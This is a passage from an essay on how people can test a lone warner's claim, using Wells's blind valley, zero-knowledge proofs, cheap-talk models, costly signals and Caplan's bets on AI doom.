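| The warner | Medium: he had data and a sense of duty, but had taught himself seismology | High: a professor with data and a sense of duty |
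| The critics | High: they mocked him and had hotels to fill | Medium: some mocked him, while others answered with harvest figures |

Ehrlich scores about as well as Smith. A stricter scorer could mark Ehrlich down because he was not an expert on farming, but Smith was not a trained seismologist either. Clarke's point about critics is more useful here, since some of Ehrlich's opponents did dispute his reasoning in detail. Still, the total score is not much of a guide if the choice between the two warnings depends on how strictly someone scores one or two signs.

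### A list drawn from successes

Clarke and Eddy based their list of signs on seven warnings that came true. To know whether a sign is useful, they would also need to know how often it appears among warnings that did not come true. If 90 per cent of true warners are experts with an off-putting manner, but so are 90 per cent of false ones, those traits don't help distinguish the two groups.

In *Book review*, Bayesian Investor complains that the book gives only a little attention to failed warnings such as *The Population Bomb*. The reviewer, who picks shares for a living, is unimpressed by its story of an analyst who foresaw the near-collapse of the bank Citigroup in 2008. He writes that thousands of equally competent people warn that something is wrong with some company, and that he sees too little difference between the warnings that come true and those that don't.

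He also tried the coefficient on one of the book's successes, the warnings that the financier Bernie Madoff was running a fraud. He scored the warner high, the decision makers moderate, and both the warning and the critics low, and concluded that he would have given the case fairly low priority. He suspected that Clarke and Eddy would disagree with his scores. If people who know the book and the outcome can't agree on the scores, officials are unlikely to agree on them in advance.

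The Fukushima nuclear disaster offered a better comparison, because several people had warned that Japan's defences ignored evidence of a huge tsunami in 869. Somebody listened to at least one of them and protected another nuclear plant. The only difference Bayesian Investor could find in the book was that the successful warner had perhaps been more confident or louder, but cranks can also be confident and loud.

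No published test seems to have compared the coefficient's scores for true and false warnings. A fair test would collect warnings before anyone knew the outcome, or at least hide the outcome from the scorers, so that hindsight could not influence the scores. The book named several experts whose warnings were still unresolved in 2017, including some about pandemics. COVID-19 arrived less than three years later, but one success on a subject that many people were already worried about is weak evidence that the coefficient works.

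A study of public warnings between 1948 and 1971 included false warnings as well as true ones. The clearest sign of a true warning was a reputable scientific source. Warnings that reached the press from scientists working in a conventional way at orthodox institutions were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. This sign could help an audience decide which warnings to investigate first, but it would have put Ehrlich, a Stanford professor, ahead of Smith, a government official.

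## How a lone observer can let others test the claim

An observer with no reputation can sometimes offer the audience a test. In the 1904 story, as Standard Ebooks reproduces it, Nuñez tries this several times. When a villager comes to fetch him on his first evening, Nuñez steps quietly off the path, sure that a blind man will never find him. The villager hears him and tells him not to trample on the grass.

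Some days later, Nuñez sees Pedro on the path called Seventeen, too far off for anyone to hear or smell, and announces that Pedro will soon arrive. An old man objects that Pedro has no business on that path. Pedro then turns off and walks back towards the outer wall, and when Nuñez later asks him to confirm where he had been, Pedro denies being on the path. Next, Nuñez takes one villager up the meadow and promises to describe everything that happens among the houses. He can see people coming and going, but the villagers care only about what happens inside and behind the windowless houses. They laugh when he cannot tell them, and he picks up the spade.

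Nuñez really had seen Pedro. His mistake was to predict where Pedro would go next, which he could not see, and then to let Pedro's word settle the matter. In the meadow he did not agree on the questions beforehand, and the villagers asked ones that no sighted person could have answered. A useful test must be one the audience can score and the observer can pass if the claim is true.

The villagers could have run such a test. They can hear a man's slightest gesture from a dozen paces, so Nuñez would have to stand two hundred paces away. One villager would draw a pebble from a bag and raise an arm if it was smooth. Another would stand beside Nuñez and remember whether he said the arm was raised. After twenty draws, the two villagers would compare the pebbles drawn with his answers, relying only on touch, hearing and each other.

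Nuñez once shows the value of sight by accident. When a young man hits him at twilight, Nuñez hits back and wins, and afterwards nobody wants to fight him. But a strong blind man might have won too, and the villagers still think Nuñez is an idiot.

### Two balls and a colour-blind sceptic

Columbia University's *Zero Knowledge Proof in a Nutshell* describes a test much like the one with the pebbles. Peggy has two balls, one red and one green, that are otherwise identical. Victor, who is colour-blind, doubts that she can tell them apart. He shows her one in each hand, puts both hands behind his back, swaps the balls or leaves them, and brings them out again. Then he asks whether he swapped them.

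If Peggy can see the difference, she is always right, but if she is guessing, she has a 1/2 chance of being right in each round and a (1/2)^n chance of being right in all n rounds. A perfect score therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2^n, which will soon convince even a very doubtful Victor. In this table, he starts by giving her claim a 1 in 1,000 chance.

| Rounds, all correct | Chance that a guesser would do as well | Victor's probability that she can tell |
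|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 3% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 51% |
| 20 | About 1 in a million | 99.9% |

Victor should toss a coin to decide whether to swap, because a guesser could learn his habits. He should also make sure that the balls weigh the same and have no scratches. Even then, Peggy has shown only that she can tell the balls apart, since she would do just as well if she had always called red "green".

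Observers make mistakes, so the two sides need to agree on a pass mark in advance. An observer who is right nine times in ten has only a 12 per cent chance of a perfect score over twenty rounds. With a pass mark of sixteen, she would pass about 96 per cent of the time, while a guesser would pass about 0.6 per cent of the time. Nuñez, by contrast, relied on a single walk by Pedro.

People who were not in the room may suspect that Peggy and Victor rehearsed the whole thing. Similarly, if one elder tested Nuñez alone and came back convinced, the others might doubt the elder too. Having each doubter toss the coin in turn would be better.

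A perfect score would show that Nuñez can see, but not that the cliff will fall. It could still determine whether the villagers should leave. Suppose that after hearing his warning they think there is a 10 per cent chance that he can see. The chance of a slide is 8 per cent if he can, as before, and the usual 0.1 per cent if he cannot. The overall chance is then about 0.9 per cent, just below the 1 per cent at which they should leave. A perfect score would raise it to 8 per cent. Further rounds would not raise it higher, because the remaining doubt is about what the crack will do.

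An impressive demonstration can easily make people forget this limit. In 1504 Christopher Columbus was stranded in Jamaica, and the islanders had stopped feeding his crew. He saw in his almanac that a lunar eclipse was coming, and told the islanders that God would darken the moon in anger at them. The moon darkened, and they brought food. They had good evidence that Columbus could foretell an eclipse, but no evidence that God was angry.

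### Proofs by question and answer

The two-ball test is a simple example of an interactive proof in computer science, in which a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a statement is true. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) compares an ordinary proof to one that people can write down in a book, and an interactive proof to one that a lecturer can explain in class, where listeners can ask questions at crucial points.

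An interactive proof must let an honest prover almost always convince the verifier of a true statement, while giving any prover only a tiny chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) point out in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* that the verifier therefore does not have to trust the prover, only the randomness of the verifier's own coin tosses.

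Goldwasser and colleagues' first example uses remainders. A square number divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 1, 2 or 4, or no remainder if it is a multiple of 7. It never leaves 3, 5 or 6. Anyone can check whether a square can leave a given remainder when the divisor is small, but the researchers knew of no fast way to check when the divisor is very large and its factors are secret. A prover who claims that no square leaves a remainder of 3 can convince a verifier as follows.

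1. The verifier secretly picks a random number, squares it and finds the remainder, which is 1, 2 or 4.
2. The verifier tosses a coin. On heads, the verifier sends that remainder to the prover. On tails, the verifier first multiplies it by 3 and takes the remainder again, which turns 1, 2 and 4 into 3, 6 and 5.
3. The prover says whether the coin came up heads or tails.

If the claim is true, the two kinds of number never overlap, and a prover who can tell them apart names every toss correctly. If the claim were false, both kinds would be remainders of squares and would look exactly alike, so the prover could only guess. The chance of guessing all n tosses correctly is again (1/2)^n, so a long run of correct answers makes the verifier confident of something they could not have worked out alone.

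This works because the verifier tossed the coin and so already knows the answer to each question. Nobody in the valley knows in advance whether the cliff will fall, so they cannot test Nuñez on it in the same way.

Computer-checked proofs also let people accept a result they cannot follow. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof that no way of packing equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Twelve referees studied it for years and said they were 99 per cent certain it was right. Hales and his colleagues then rewrote it in steps small enough for a computer to check, and finished in 2014. A reader who accepts the result now has to trust the checking program and be sure that the formal statement means what it seems to mean.

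Such a program can check only claims stated formally. It could confirm that a slab of a given weight, on a slope of a given angle, must slide once friction drops below a given level. The villagers would still have to find out the weight, angle and friction of their own cliff.

### Forecasting the early signs

Nuñez could also predict a smaller event that should come before the slide, such as small stones falling from a particular ledge tonight, which the villagers could hear for themselves. Suppose stones would fall on 60 per cent of nights if a slide were coming this week, and on 10 per cent otherwise. Hearing them then has a likelihood ratio of 6. A quiet night has a ratio of 40 divided by 90, or 0.44, and should count against his warning.

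| Chance of a slide after his warning | If stones fall | If no stones fall |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 35% | 4% |
| 0.9% | 5% | 0.4% |

In the first row, the villagers should leave whatever the result, so waiting for it only exposes them to another night of risk from the cliff. In the second row, their decision depends on the forecast, since one result puts the danger above 1 per cent and the other leaves it below. An audience that demands a test should first ask whether any result would change its decision.

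A crank can pass this kind of test by predicting things that happen anyway. If stones fall from that ledge on most nights, hearing them tonight is little evidence for the warning. A crank can also make twenty vague forecasts and later mention only the three that came true, so the elders should hear every forecast in advance and count how many come true.

The small event must also have the same cause as the large one. Falling stones, for example, are more relevant if they come from the edge of the crack. The need for a shared cause may explain why accuracy on short-range questions was such a poor guide to which forecasters to trust about extinction. Some disasters may have no early signs, so an honest observer would have no small event to forecast.

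### Instruments and divided arguments

A second sighted climber who reached his own conclusion would help Nuñez a great deal, but there may not be one. An instrument can sometimes help instead by turning the evidence into something the audience can perceive. *Showing without Telling*, from the Weizmann Institute, mentions that a device for measuring wavelength could convince a colour-blind person that two cards differ in colour, though it would be expensive and inconvenient.

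The villagers could test Nuñez's warning with only a cord. He could lead two of them up to the crack and let them stretch the cord between pegs on either side. If they came back three days later and found it snapped, they would know the rock was moving without having to take his word for it. Builders do much the same when they cement a strip of glass across a crack in a wall and wait to see if it breaks.

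People who distrust the observer may also distrust his instrument, so they should first try it on something they understand. The villagers could stretch a cord across a gap in an old wall and drive in a wedge to widen it. This would show them how the cord behaves, but not how far the crack can open before the cliff gives way. Giuliani's radon detectors had a similar weakness as a guide to earthquakes.

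Nuñez can also divide his argument among people who can each judge part of it. Anybody can leave a full, sealed jar out on a freezing night and feel in the morning that the ice has burst it. The men who tend the water channels can say whether a spring below the cliff has dried up, as it might if water were collecting behind the rock. A mason can judge whether a slab of that shape would rest safely on a slope. If they all accept their own parts, only the rest of the argument is still in dispute.

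Somebody still has to check that the parts fit together. For example, the mason may have been thinking of dry rock when the argument is about wet rock. Small doubts about each part also add up, just as they do when one listener judges the whole argument.

When there are too many steps to check them all, the observer can commit himself to every step before the audience picks some at random to check. Columbia University describes a protocol by the cryptographers Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir that works this way. Peggy, who is proving her identity, sends Victor two numbers, and he then chooses one and asks for its square root. If Peggy is an impostor, she can prepare the square root of either number but not both, so Victor has an even chance of catching her in each round.

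Spot checks are a good way to expose somebody who makes up a lot of his evidence. If five of an argument's twenty steps are false, a reader who checks eight at random will find at least one of them 95 per cent of the time. Spot checks are much worse for finding a single honest mistake. If only one step is false, the same reader will miss it 60 per cent of the time, and one false step may ruin the argument.

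### Why words alone may carry little information

The villagers could avoid this trouble if they believed what Nuñez said. Economists have studied when a hearer can believe "cheap talk", meaning statements a speaker can make without giving anything up. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who knows something and a receiver who has to act on what the sender says. It shows that the sender reveals only a rough range in which the truth lies, and that messages can be more informative when the two want more similar things.

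The simplest case of their model shows why. The danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only Nuñez knows it. The villagers want to take precautions that match the danger exactly. Nuñez is more cautious and wants them to go 0.1 further. If they believed whatever number he gave, he would always report 0.1 more than the true danger, so they cannot assume his number is accurate.

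He can still tell them truthfully whether the danger is above or below 0.3. If he says "below", they respond at 0.15, the middle of that range, and if he says "above", they respond at 0.65. When the danger is exactly 0.3, he wants them to choose 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. He prefers 0.15 for any smaller danger and 0.65 for any larger one, so he has no reason to lie. If he wanted their response to exceed the danger by only 0.01, he could truthfully report as many as seven grades of danger. If he wanted it to exceed the danger by 0.25 or more, they could learn nothing from what he said.

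In the extreme case, a speaker wants the same action whatever the truth is. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) notes that such a speaker's messages never carry information. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the same model gives the example of a firm that asks job applicants how good they are, and they all say they are good. If the elders think Nuñez wants them to leave the valley whether or not the cliff is safe, they will learn nothing from his warning that it is about to fall.

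But Nuñez lives under the same cliff and would probably die in the same slide, so his interests are close to the elders'. Their main complaint is that he is deluded. The cheap talk model does not cover this, because it assumes the sender always knows the truth. It explains only why people discount a warning from somebody with something to gain.

### Accepting a cost

A warning is more credible when the speaker gives something up to make it, but not every sacrifice works the same way. Kartik's *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* distinguishes signals that require a smaller sacrifice from some senders than from others from "burning money", where every sender loses the same amount. If Nuñez threw his coat on the fire, he would lose a coat whether or not he believed in the slide. If he slept beyond the wall every night, he would be cold either way, but he would also be safer if the cliff fell, so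 the cold would be more worthwhile if he believed his own warning than if he were pretending.

Some economists think most prophets of doom would fail such a test. In an Econlib article (2013), one writer describes challenging people who say that oil is about to run out to invest in oil futures. Few do, so he suspects that many do not really believe their own predictions. He had raised similar challenges about Harold Camping, an American radio preacher who announced that the world would end on 21 May 2011.

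Camping's followers did believe him. In the two weeks before that date, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues offered 23 of them a choice between $5 at once and a larger sum, up to $500, four weeks later (*The Economics of Faith*, 2012). Nearly all preferred the $5 to any later amount. Someone who cared only about the expected payment would turn down $500 only if they thought the world had less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving until then. The 29 Seventh-day Adventists in the study, who also expected a day of judgement but had no date for it, were about as patient as people in ordinary experiments.

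The choices were private, so the followers were not showing off to one another. The sample was small, and about half the people approached declined to take part, but that hardly weakens the main lesson. These people gave up real money for a belief that had proved false by 22 May. A sacrifice can show that a speaker is sincere, but not that the speaker is right. If Nuñez slept in the snow every night, the elders could rule out that he was lying, but they never thought he was.

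### Bets on the end of the world

A pessimist who wins an ordinary bet on the end of the world cannot collect. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, describes a way round this in which the optimist pays first. In 2017 he gave Yudkowsky $100 in a bet on whether AI would end the world by 1 January 2030. If any biological humans are still alive on the surface of the Earth on that date, Yudkowsky will pay him back $200, adjusted for inflation.

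On these terms, the expected repayment is less than $100 only if the chance of doom is above 50 per cent, so a person who couldn't get the money any other way and didn't mind when he spent it should accept only if he thought doom more likely than not. But $100 grows to about $200 in thirteen years at 5.5 per cent interest above inflation, so Caplan calls this mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below that level.

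The bet reveals less about Yudkowsky's beliefs than it seems to, because a bank loan would not need repaying after the end of the world either. If he could borrow $100 at 2 per cent above inflation, he would owe only about $129 in 2030 if the world survived, and nothing if it did not. However likely he thought the end of the world was, he would do at least as well with the loan. He may have accepted the bet to make a public point, or because he enjoyed it.

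Refusing such a bet reveals even less. Nuñez thinks a disaster is likely enough to justify leaving, but that might mean a chance of only 8 per cent. If somebody offered him $100 now, a fair repayment after a safe week would be about $109. He should turn down an offer that required him to repay $200, and the villagers would be wrong to take his refusal as proof that he did not mean what he said.

*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a bet with harsher terms for the pessimist. Caplan paid Greg Colbourn, who also expects AI to destroy humanity, $250 in return for $500 after inflation if the world survives to the same date. Colbourn is in effect borrowing at 19 per cent a year or more. Caplan adds that he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last few years, which he thinks they would do if they took their own view seriously. That is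 a fair challenge to someone who is nearly certain of doom, but someone who puts the chance at 20 per cent would still have an 80 per cent chance of having to repay the debt, and might prefer to spend the years before then trying to prevent the disaster.

The optimist also has to trust the pessimist to have the money at the end. Colbourn had earlier accepted a bet of 10,000 euros, which the other party describes in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*. In the discussion there, Colbourn said a smaller sum would not have had the same impact, and that he had offered to bet as much as $250,000. But he was finding it hard to guarantee other people that he would pay.

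People can avoid most of these problems by betting on an early sign of the disaster, because they can settle the bet before anyone is killed. If Nuñez is sure of the slide, he might put the chance of stones falling tonight at 60 per cent, while the elders put it at 10 per cent. Both sides should then be glad to bet a loaf of bread on it at even odds. By morning, the result will give the elders a better idea of whether to leave.
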